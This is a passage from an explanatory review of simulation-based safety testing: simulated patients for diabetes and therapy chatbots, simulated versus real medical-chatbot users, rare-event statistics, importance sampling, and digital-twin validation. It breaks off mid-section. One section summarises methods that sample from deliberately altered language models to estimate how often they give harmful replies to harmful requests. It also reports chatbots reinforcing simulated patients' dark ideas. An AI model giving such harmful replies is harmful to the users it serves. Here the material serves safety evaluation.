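In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) used the simulator to show what can go wrong when testers rely on records alone. They generated 100 days of records for each of ten virtual adults, who chose their insulin doses as people with diabetes commonly do, mainly by dividing the carbohydrate in a meal by a personal ratio. They trained a neural network on part of the data to forecast glucose and compared it with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas. Loop's forecaster has separate rules for the effects of food and insulin.

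The network's typical error in predictions 30 minutes ahead was 11.6 mg/dL on records it had not seen, compared with 18.5 mg/dL for Loop.

Each forecaster then guided treatment. After every meal, a controller picked 50 insulin doses at random, used the forecaster to predict the effect of each, and gave the one with the lowest predicted risk. With the network, the virtual patients spent 77.1% of the time in the target range, compared with 86.2% with Loop, a difference of about two hours a day. The network also caused more low glucose, which is more dangerous than high glucose.

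In the network's training records, large meals almost always came with large insulin doses, so the network could not separate their effects and sometimes predicted that insulin would raise glucose. Its error four hours ahead was 22.7 mg/dL for combinations of meal and dose like those in the training data, and 62.8 mg/dL for other combinations. Loop's error was around 50 mg/dL for both.

The records in this experiment came from the same virtual patients as the treatment test, so poor data quality cannot explain the result. A developer with perfect copies of health records would still have chosen the worse forecaster. The researchers found the same link between food and insulin in a standard set of real patient data. They do not conclude that rules beat machine learning in general, and a comparison of two forecasters on ten virtual adults could not show that.

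### Simulated patients in therapy

Testing a therapy chatbot requires synthetic patients that can hold a conversation. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built 15 patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five patient types with three levels of readiness to change. The types came from a study of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence and included young adults with few other problems and older people with severe, long-lasting illness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played all the patients.

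Each patient has ten internal states, including hopelessness, craving and confidence, rated from 1 to 5. When the chatbot writes something, the language model works through five steps:

1. It interprets the message in light of the patient's beliefs.
2. It updates the ten ratings, for example raising hopelessness from 4 to 5.
3. It writes down a reason, such as that the therapist ignored the patient's struggle.
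4. It chooses a way of coping, such as changing the subject.
5. It writes the patient's reply.

After each session, a language model also generates the events of the patient's next week. It writes a journal entry, updates the ratings and determines whether any of ten harms occurred, from neglected duties to suicide.

Four of the study's six "AI agents" were ordinary chatbots: ChatGPT with almost no instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini each with instructions for motivational interviewing (a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change), and the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. The fifth was a chatbot told to shame its patients, and the sixth was a printed booklet about drinking, which the patients "read" in pieces. Each agent was used in 30 courses of treatment, with the more common types of patient appearing more often. Each course was meant to have four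 weekly sessions, for a total of 720, but only 369 took place because many patients dropped out or died by suicide in the simulation.

All 30 patients of the deliberately harmful chatbot left after one session. The results for the others were:

| Agent | Left after the first session, out of 30 | Harms over the whole course | Severe breakdowns during sessions | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, few instructions | 17 | 217 | 7 | 3 |
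| Gemini, counselling instructions | 12 | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 8 | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 2 | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The first column, which follows from the study's regression coefficients, casts doubt on the ranking by total harms. Steenstra and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT with few instructions was the safest and that counselling instructions made it more dangerous. But a patient who leaves after a week can't add to the harm total in later weeks. The agents that lost the most patients early tended to have the fewest harms, and the booklet, which lost almost nobody, had the most.

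In the first week, when every agent still had all its patients, the differences were much smaller. ChatGPT with counselling instructions had about 13% more harms than ChatGPT without them, compared with 67% more over the whole course. The booklet had the fewest harms that week. The researchers recognise this effect of dropout in the harmful chatbot, whose patients had few suicidal crises because they left before one could develop. A fair comparison would divide each total by the number of weeks simulated.

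The transcripts are more informative than the totals. In one course of treatment, a simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI therapist discussed ways out of the mine instead of asking about the patient. Later it accepted that the patient's mind was a torture machine and agreed that someone had thrown the patient away like rubbish. The patient then died by suicide in the simulation. The researchers found that the main cause of the breakdowns was this pattern, in which patient and chatbot dwell on a dark idea together.

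The number of breakdowns is less certain, because a language model counted them. In a check on 40 Reddit posts, it recognised all 20 threats of suicide or violence, but labelled three of ten severe breakdowns "no crisis". It raised no false alarms, so its errors leaned towards missing crises, although the study describes them as leaning towards caution.

Steenstra and colleagues also calculated that 30 courses per agent were enough, because more would hardly narrow the uncertainty. Under their method, a single course could count as enough for harms that never occurred. But a harm that never appears in 30 courses could still have a true rate of almost 10%.

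### Checking the patients

The researchers checked the patients in two ways. First, each patient filled in standard questionnaires on 26 characteristics. The answers matched the intended characteristics well, with correlations of 0.97 for hopelessness and 0.61 for negative beliefs about oneself. But the language model was given the patient's description and ratings when it answered. The match therefore shows that the model follows its instructions consistently, which it would do equally well if they described a kind of person who does not exist.

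In the second check, six professionals and three graduate students read 30 first sessions and rated their realism. The average was 3.77 out of 5, and the statement that the patient could pass for a real one scored 3.47. Several readers complained of dramatic or clinical language, and one compared a patient's lines to a Disney film. The invented weeks scored highest, at 4.27. The readers knew that the patients were simulated and had no real transcripts for comparison, so these scores measure whether the stories are believable, not whether real patients would have had the same weeks.

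### Why a simulated suicide is not an observed harm

In these sessions, only the chatbot's replies are observations of the system under test. The rest is a chain of guesses by another language model: that a reply increased the patient's hopelessness, that the following week went badly, and that the therapist was partly to blame. Asking a model to choose from a list that contains only harms may also make it more likely to report harm. Four of the 30 simulated patients who read the booklet died by suicide within a month, and 13% is far too high to be a real rate for people reading about alcohol.

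Low glucose in the diabetes simulator is also a simulated result rather than an observed harm, but the simulator's equations describe quantities that doctors can measure, and studies have linked low readings to later episodes in real people. Nobody has linked a simulated hopelessness score to later harm in real people. Even a correct prediction of distress or dropout would need interpretation, because good therapy can make people feel worse for a while, and people with milder alcohol problems often leave after a session or two however good the care is.

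Steenstra and colleagues accept that simulated harms are only a stand-in for real ones. But they argue that a chatbot that goes along with a simulated patient's delusion could do the same with a real patient's, and that this is reason enough not to release it. This use of the method is sound if a real patient could plausibly write the same messages and a clinician judges the reply itself. Like the generated videos of robots, the simulated sessions can reveal a danger but not how common it is.

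In a separate study, nine people used a dashboard of the results: three mental health professionals, two AI engineers, two people who test AI systems for weaknesses, and two policy experts. They rated its usefulness and trustworthiness at 4.04 out of 5, and the clinicians saw a use for it in training. This is reasonable evidence that such people can navigate the dashboard and want something like it, but with only two or three people from each profession, it is little evidence about any one profession. The study also could not determine whether their decisions were right, because nobody knows how the chatbots would have affected real patients. Some participants were sceptical until the researchers explained how they had checked the synthetic patients, so their trust depended on checks that never compared the synthetic patients' outcomes with real ones.

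The nine most often asked for a comparison with human counsellors. *MentalHospital* (2026) provides one for psychiatry, testing 12 language models, 8 experts and 14 trainees in the same simulated consultations. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees beat the strongest medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. But the experts scored 1.22 for expressed empathy, against 2.16 for the best models. Experienced psychiatrists may be brisk with a patient they know is simulated, or the measure may favour saying kind things at length. A human baseline can therefore reveal problems with the test as well as with the AI.

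### The same chatbots with real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results with simulated patients predict results with real people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or a persistent cold, and the researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms. The participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

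The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o replaced the people and played a patient with no medical knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People helped by a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people helped by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

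People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions. In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also often failed to use the right suggestion when they got it. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

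The simulated people made the chatbots look safer than they were. In judging what level of care was needed, the simulated people did about as well as the models did alone. Their answers were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten were right or all ten were wrong.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. At a slope of 0.33, a scenario that was 30 points easier for simulated people was only about 10 points easier for real people. The slopes are low partly because of the all-or-nothing scores. If simulated scores are either 0% or 100% and real ones range from 20% to 60%, the slope cannot be much above 0.4 even if both agree on which scenarios are hard. But two of the three slopes were also too uncertain to show that any relationship existed.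 For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the simulation gave no useful guidance there.

The study is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and the researchers tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient. Its models all date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. More medical knowledge would not solve the problem by itself, because the models already named a relevant condition almost every time when working alone. A newer chatbot might do better by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation, but a developer would need to test that with people.

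Bean and colleagues conclude that safety testing has to include real users. Simulated patients may still be useful for finding faults. In two real conversations, people described a bleed in the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulation that varied the wording of its messages could have found this inconsistency. However, the results rule out using such simulated patients, without further checks, to estimate how often the public would get the right help.

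### Patients missing from the data

Developers can generate any number of synthetic patients, but only from existing measurements. If a hospital's records include five people from a minority group, a generator can produce 500 more. An AI system's failure rate on those 500 will look precise but still rest on data from five people. If all five had mild illness, most of the 500 will too.

A set of synthetic patients sometimes leaves out a whole population. The UVA/Padova simulator covers type 1 diabetes, but 90–95% of diabetes cases are type 2. Testing an insulin controller on the simulator clearly doesn't show that it is safe for people with type 2. An omission is harder to notice when the missing people have the same diagnosis as the simulated patients.

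In the therapy study, a trait shared by 1% of people with alcohol dependence would have appeared in about 15 of the 1,484 people behind the five patient types, too few to shape any type. The severe, long-lasting type, which makes up 9% of the population, had only three courses of treatment with each agent. If a chatbot seriously harmed 20% of such patients, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three was harmed. A tester looking for harm should therefore run more of the severe patients, then weight the results to match their share of the population.

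Each type also had just one patient at each level of readiness, with a fixed age, gender and ethnicity. If a chatbot did badly with one patient, the researchers could not tell which of these traits was responsible. They could run the same patient with only the ethnicity changed, but the difference would show how Gemini portrays people of that ethnicity. Seshadri and colleagues found the gap between speakers of two varieties of English only because they had recruited speakers of both.

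## How do simulated runs become a risk estimate?

The simplest estimate of risk is the share of runs that end in harm. If 30 of 1,000 simulated conversations end in harm, the estimate is 3%. With n runs and an estimated rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.54 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.9% to 4.1%. If the tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the simulated system's true rate of harm. The interval does not account for how the real system's rate may differ from the simulated one.

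### When no run fails

The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it then gives a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. The tester can instead work out how high the true rate, p, could be before an unbroken series of harmless runs became implausible. The chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n simulated runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.3%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

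He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, give a more general version. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below ε is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. They cite targets of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. Demonstrating these rates would take 30,000 items or three billion flight hours without a failure, by the rule of three.

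The runs have to be independent. Suppose a test of 1,000 runs repeats each of ten conversations 100 times, and the chatbot responds the same way each time a conversation is repeated. The tester then has only ten separate results, and the limit is 26% instead of 0.3%.

The runs also have to test the same version of the system. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, criticised Google and Tesla on this point. Both companies kept updating their self-driving software, so the newest version had not driven all the miles they claimed.

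Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more runs than setting a limit on it. The standard error as a share of the rate itself is

√((1 − p) / (p · n))

If p is 1 in 100,000, getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 10 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. For rare failures, the relative error is close to 1/√k, where k is the number of failures, so the tester needs a way to collect failures faster.

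### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in real use, then corrects for this. As before, p(x) is the share of real use that situation x makes up, and h(x) is the probability of harm in it. Let q(x) be the situation's share of the test. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the risk unchanged:

Σₓ p(x) · h(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

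The right-hand side is an average over the test's own mixture of situations, as long as each failure counts with weight w = p(x)/q(x). The estimate from n runs is therefore

(1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if run i ended in harm and 0 if it did not.

In the earlier chatbot example, one conversation in 1,000 involved an emergency that the user played down, and the chatbot gave way in 30% of those. If such emergencies make up half of a test of 1,000 conversations, the 500 emergencies produce about 150 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 150 × 0.002/1,000, or 3 in 10,000, which is the correct rate over all conversations. Its relative standard error is about 7%. Plain counting would need about 700,000 conversations for the same precision.

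The reduction in runs can be much larger. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the tester finds a mixture of situations that makes it 1,000 times as common and gives every failure the same weight, 0.001. About 1% of runs then fail, so 10,000 runs produce the necessary 100 failures, whereas plain counting needs 10 million runs.

Real weights are rarely so even. Suppose that the chatbot fails in 10 of every million conversations, nine times because the user argued and once because the user misspelt the name of a medicine. The tester has thought only of arguments, so the test makes those failures 1,000 times as common but leaves the misspelling failures at their normal rate. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that no misspelling failure appears. The estimate is then about 9 per million, and the tester cannot tell from its standard error that a cause is missing. If one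 does appear, it has a weight of 1 and counts as much as 1,000 of the others, so the estimate jumps to about 109 per million. The method is right on average over many tests, but a single test will usually give an estimate that is slightly too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

If the test never includes a situation in which the system can fail, the estimate is too low even on average. So q(x) must be above zero wherever failure is possible.

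In theory, the tester should choose only failing runs, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would need to know the failure rate to calculate that weight, so practical methods approximate this way of choosing runs.

### Early tests of self-driving cars

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used importance sampling to test a simulated car's response when another car cuts in ahead of it. They worked in four steps:

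1. Fit probability distributions to real driving. The researchers used more than 170,000 recorded lane changes in which the gap was closing, and modelled the other car's speed, the gap and the time left before a collision.
2. Shift the distributions towards more dangerous lane changes.
3. Simulate the car's response to lane changes drawn from the shifted distributions.
4. Weight each crash by its true probability divided by its probability under the shifted distributions.

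The cross-entropy method determines how far to shift the distributions. The tester simulates a batch of lane changes, shifts the distributions towards those that ended badly, and repeats until the distributions settle.

Zhao and colleagues report that this made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster, measured in miles driven rather than in lane changes simulated. For conflicts, in which the cars came too close but did not necessarily crash, it cut the miles by a factor of about 2,800. Importance sampling accounted for a factor of 16, because it needed 364 simulated lane changes where plain counting needed 5,900. The rest came from leaving out the uneventful miles between lane changes.

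Importance sampling itself can save far more runs for crashes, which are much rarer. Huang and colleagues used 7,840 runs to estimate a crash probability of about 7 in 10 million lane changes. They calculated that plain counting would need 55 million runs. That is about 1,700 times as many as they used, even including the 24,000 runs they needed to find a good sampling distribution.

At that rate, a batch of 1,000 lane changes would rarely contain a crash, so the search would have had nothing to start from. Huang and colleagues therefore began by counting near misses as crashes and tightened the definition as the search went on. They also recommend giving each part of the distribution a minimum share of the tests, such as 1%. Otherwise, the search would permanently drop any part that produced no crashes in a single batch.

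### Rare replies from language models

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, and a harmful one may appear only once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests.

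To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would have written it:

w = P_original(reply) / P_altered(reply)

This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, although 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request. But a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in those replies, so the check is weakest for the rarest failures.

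In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. To check their results, they used more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently.

A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences multiply. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 130 times as likely. Training a model to produce an event can also make it repeat the few versions that are easiest to find, leaving other versions with enormous weights. Yang and colleagues therefore train the altered model to produce the event more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They adjust the penalty according to how uneven the weights have become.

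For one family of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even including the compute used for training. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in 100 million from one in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new version of a model has halved the risk. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the spread of the estimates takes many samples.

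Both methods need access to the model's internals, which the developer has but an outside assessor usually doesn't. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the unaltered model and shifts its sampling budget towards the partial replies that look most informative.

These studies estimate h(x) for one prompt at a time. To estimate the risk across all use, the tester also needs p(x), the mixture of prompts that real users send. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the tester needs estimates for many wordings of each request.

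In principle, the method also works for an agent that takes many steps in a simulated environment. The environment's probabilities are the same for the original and altered agents, so they cancel, and the weight depends only on the agent's choices.

### Combining cheap and expensive simulators

A tester often has a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one. The fast one can help choose which tests to run on the slow one, and the risk estimate then uses only the slow one's results. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) tried this in *Transfer Importance Sampling*, using a scenario in which a hidden pedestrian steps into the road in front of a self-driving car in varying light and weather.

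1. They ran 200 tests in a two-dimensional simulator and used the results to build a surrogate that predicts the probability of a collision, c(x), in any situation x.
2. They drew situations from the realistic distribution p(x) and kept each with probability c(x), so most of the harmless ones dropped out.
3. They ran the remaining situations in a three-dimensional simulator, where the car's software had to recognise the pedestrian from camera images.
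4. They weighted each collision by C/c(x), where C is the average of c(x) over p(x).

The collision rate in the three-dimensional simulator was about 0.45%. The surrogate built from the two-dimensional simulator predicted 2.4%, and one built from an even cruder simulator, which did not use the car's own software, predicted 26.4%. Either would have been a poor estimate on its own, but both led to roughly the right answer when the researchers used them only to choose tests. To leave only a 1% chance that the true rate was more than 50% above the estimate, they needed:

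| How they chose the tests | Runs in the 3D simulator | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,326 | $100 |
| With a surrogate of the 3D simulator | 1,318, plus 200 to build the surrogate | $29 |
| With a surrogate of the 2D simulator | 137 | $4 |
| With a surrogate of the cruder 2D simulator | 1,765 | $34 |

The figure of 137 makes the method look better than it is. When the researchers continued past that point, the estimate drifted downwards, and after 495 runs the top of its confidence interval was about 30% below the true rate. At run 1,533, a collision occurred to which the surrogate had assigned a very low probability, and the estimate jumped. About 70% of the collisions happened between 7 and 9 in the evening, when the low sun blinded the car's camera. The two-dimensional simulator could not reproduce this effect well. The misspelt medicine names in the earlier example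 would cause the same problem.

The remedy is to raise very small values of c(x) to a minimum. A collision in a situation with a predicted probability of 0.0001 has a weight of 0.024/0.0001 = 240. If the tester sets a minimum of 1%, no weight can exceed about 3.4, though more of the computationally intensive runs will be harmless. Winkelmann and colleagues left out this minimum to test the method without it. The cruder simulator, which overestimated the danger almost everywhere, gave a stable estimate but needed 13 times as many runs. A tester who is unsure of the simulator used to predict c(x) should therefore prefer one that overestimates the danger to one that underestimates it.

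Gong and colleagues, whose cut-in tests appeared earlier, instead model a slow simulator's result as a fast one's result plus a correction, and learn both as they test. They choose each test as before, but divide its expected benefit by its computing time to decide which simulator to use. Used alone, the fast simulators gave accident rates that were off by 8% to 217%. The worst of them took one twenty-fifth as much computing time per run as the slow simulator, but it gave so little useful information that adding it did not clearly reduce the total computing time.

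They also calculate the final accident rate from the surrogate, so its errors carry over into the result. In Winkelmann and colleagues' method, a bad surrogate wastes runs or makes the estimate unstable, but the final figure still comes from the compute-intensive simulator.

### Estimating the parts separately

When a failure of the whole system is too rare to simulate, testers can estimate how often each component fails and combine the results. *The Probabilistic Digital Twin Concept*, from the risk-assessment company DNV, proposes doing this in a digital twin of an industrial plant. Models of wear and breakdown give each component a probability of failure. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures stop the system from working, and an event tree shows what could happen next, such as a gas leak that ignites and explodes. A Bayesian network links these probabilities and updates them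 as inspection results and other data arrive.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot hits a worker only if its camera misses the person and its emergency brake also fails. If the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the brake fails in 1% of those cases, the risk is 1 in 100,000 encounters. If an inspection then finds wear that raises the brake's failure rate to 5%, the twin can immediately update its risk estimate to 5 in 100,000. The calculation has to use the brake's failure rate when the camera has missed someone, rather than its overall rate, because dust or a power fault could disable both.

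DNV points out that companies usually make risk models at the design stage and seldom update them, whereas a digital twin stays in use with the equipment. It also argues that a crude, fast model may suit safety work better than a detailed, slow one, because covering many scenarios can matter more than simulating a few accurately. That is reasonable for finding dangers, but a crude model can also give an answer that is precise but wrong.

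### What more runs cannot fix

Suppose a simulated robot fails in 4% of runs and the real one in 6%. The 95% interval is about 3.6% to 4.4% with 10,000 simulated runs, and about 3.96% to 4.04% with a million. The extra runs reduce the sampling error, which comes from chance, but not the simulator's bias of two percentage points. Both intervals exclude the true rate, and the narrower one gives a stronger false impression of accuracy.

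He and colleagues write the total as a sum. The real risk is no higher than

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap

The system gap is the error from testing a model of the AI system, such as a surrogate, and it is zero if the tester runs the real system. The environment gap is the error from everything else in the simulation, including the simulated users. If the sampling error is 0.1 percentage points and the environment gap is 2 points, the tester should spend the remaining budget on a better environment model or on real trials.

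Importance sampling does not reduce bias either. It estimates the simulator's failure rate in fewer runs, but plain counting would eventually give the same rate. Winkelmann and colleagues measured their 0.45% collision rate in a three-dimensional simulator and had no real collisions to compare it with.

### Correcting the simulation with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct the bias if the tester also runs each one in the simulator. With N simulated runs and n separate pairs, the corrected estimate is

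(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated results over the n pairs)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. In 200 separate paired trials, the real robot fails 14 times and the simulated robot 10 times, including 8 trials in which both fail. The correction is (14 − 10)/200, or two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

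The real trials alone give 7%. The corrected figure is lower because the simulated runs failed in 5% of the paired trials but only 4% of the large set, which suggests that the 200 situations were slightly harder than average.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. In six trials only the real robot failed, in two only the simulated one did, and in the other 192 the results agreed. The standard error of the average difference is

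√((8/200 − 0.02²) / 200) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The 10,000 simulated runs contribute only 0.2 points of error of their own. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is still about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the real trials alone. Reaching 1.4 points without the simulator would take about 320 real trials. A million simulated runs would hardly reduce the error further, because nearly all of what remains comes from the 200 pairs.

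The method depends on the simulator failing in the same trials as the real robot. If they had shared only one failure, which is about what chance would produce, the standard error would have been 2.3 points, and the tester would have got a better estimate by ignoring the simulator.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this danger by multiplying the simulated results by a factor β before using them. When the simulation is uninformative, β is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real trials. With the best β and plenty of simulated runs, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The reduction is about 81% when ρ is 0.9 and 25% when ρ is 0.5.

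Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested this on real driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives, so each real drive is paired with a simulated one. At intersections, they measured how close the car came to the nearest other vehicle. Using 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs, they estimated the average of this distance as precisely as with 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and the simulator hardly helped.

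*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used paired real and simulated trials to test how well a robot arm picks up and places objects. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a photograph. Software trained to put a tomato on a plate then had to do the same with the other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the width of the confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the same precision required over 25% fewer real trials.

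A second, more general control model gave a smaller saving, with a correlation of 0.59. In tests of that model from only easier starting positions, the correlation was about zero and the saving disappeared. With up to 50,000 extra simulations reusing the same objects, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000.

In these experiments, the extra simulations used more than 2,000 objects from online collections, while the real trials used the toys. The correction is valid only if both sets of objects represent the same population. If the online objects were easier to grip, the corrected score would be too high, and the paired trials would not reveal the error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robots in scenes rebuilt from images. It avoids this problem by drawing all situations from one distribution and randomly choosing which ones to test in reality.

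Luo and colleagues measured average distances, and Badithela and colleagues measured average scores. The risk of rare accidents is much harder to estimate. If a simulator gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and neither the simulated nor the real robot fails in 200 paired trials, the correction is zero. But by the rule of three, the real robot could still fail in up to 1.5% of trials, 1,500 times the simulated rate.

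Concentrating the real trials on dangerous situations helps, as it does in simulation. If the 200 trials all involve a situation that makes up 1 in 1,000 real encounters and produce no failures, the result limits that situation's contribution to the risk to 1.5 in 100,000, but gives no information about the other 999 encounters.

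## How can a digital twin be validated?

Testers can use paired real trials to correct a simulated failure rate, but only for the version of the AI system and the kinds of situation they tested. To rely on a digital twin beyond those trials, they need to know where its errors come from and whether the errors will stay the same size.

### Three different checks

Verification means checking for programming mistakes and for errors in how the computer solves the model's equations. The car in the earlier braking example should stop from 50 km/h in about 14 metres. A simulator that updates the car's position ten times a second, using the speed at the start of each interval, gives about 14.7 metres because it ignores the slowing within each interval. With 100 updates a second, it gives about 14.1 metres.

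Validation checks for mismatches between the model and the world, such as a wrong value for the grip between tyre and road. More frequent updates will not fix this kind of error. The National Academies define validation in terms of the model's intended use, so a twin can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a simulator that gets only the ranking of robots right is valid for choosing the best one, but not for estimating how often it fails.

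Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be and how much each source of error contributes. If the tester knows only that the grip is between 0.6 and 0.7, the stopping distance could be from 14 to 16.4 metres. That range is more than three times as wide as the error from the slow updates, so measuring the road's grip would help more than improving the program.

For a twin of a chatbot, verification covers the software around the language models. The tester checks that messages arrive unchanged, that runs end when they should and that each failure gets the right weight. Verification should catch mistakes like OpenAI's copying error in an old model's rate of fabricated facts. But it cannot show whether a language model plays a frightened parent correctly, because that requires a comparison with real parents.

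### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies' *Summary of Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (2024) reports that the experts consulted commonly thought publicity about digital twins outweighed the evidence of their success. Methods for measuring fidelity are mature for some equation-based models, but less so for models learned from data and for systems with many interacting parts. A twin of an AI system is often both learned from data and made of many interacting parts, since separate language models may play the user, imitate the tools and judge the result.

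The committee also found no common standards for reporting these checks, and too little attention to the uncertainty in models' outputs. A published failure rate may therefore have a margin of error that accounts only for chance variation, or no margin of error.

The committee lists validation outside the range of past data as a research need. Suppose a builder measures stopping distances at 30 and 50 km/h and draws a straight line through them. At 40 km/h, the line is wrong by only about 0.6 metres, so the model passes a test within that range. At 100 km/h, it predicts 36.5 metres when the car needs about 56. An engineer would avoid this mistake, knowing the physical law that the distance grows with the square of the speed. Nobody has a similar law for how a chatbot's failure rate changes as conversations get longer or users get sicker.

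The committee also calls for continual validation. Sensors change, data sources are added or removed, the real system can enter states that nobody foresaw when they first tested the twin, and the decision that the twin supports can change. Any of these changes can make an earlier check out of date, and a major change to the real system may require a largely new twin. Users should learn of every update to the twin and how it affected the results of these checks. The committee accepts that so much checking will almost certainly slow the development of digital twins.

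### Why past records cannot certify a twin

The obvious way to validate a twin, comparing its predictions with records of what happened, can go badly wrong when the twin has to predict the effect of an action. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example about brakes.

Suppose, in their example, that half the cars in a fleet have new brake pads and half have old ones. Hard braking stops 98% of the cars with new pads in time but only 60% of those with old pads, because many of them skid. Drivers with old pads know it and brake gently. If the records leave out the age of the pads, hard braking appears to work 98% of the time, but it would work only 79% of the time if every car braked hard. Judged against these records, a twin that correctly predicts 79% would look less accurate than one that wrongly predicts 98%.

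Cornish and colleagues call a twin correct if, for any starting condition and any sequence of actions, its range of outcomes matches what would happen if someone really took those actions. It doesn't have to predict each individual case. They show that even unlimited records cannot establish that a twin is correct if people sometimes chose actions other than the ones being simulated. The records don't show how a car that braked gently would have fared if it had braked hard, so different answers fit them equally well.

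Certifying a twin from records therefore requires the further assumption that no hidden cause influenced both the action and the result. This holds if whoever chose the action relied only on recorded information and chance. A randomised trial meets this condition by design, but doctors' decisions rarely do, because doctors may act on things they never write down, such as a patient looking grey.

AI systems have an advantage here. If a log contains everything a chatbot received, including its hidden instructions, the chatbot cannot have acted on anything outside the log. Its developer can also test two kinds of reply on randomly chosen users. The advantage disappears if a person sometimes overrides the system for unrecorded reasons. Even a complete log gives no direct evidence about actions the system never took.

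### Proving a twin wrong

Records can still refute a twin, even when hidden causes are present. Suppose that doctors gave a treatment to 60% of patients, and 20% of those patients came to harm. To find the harm rate if everyone had received it, the tester considers the two extremes for the other 40%:

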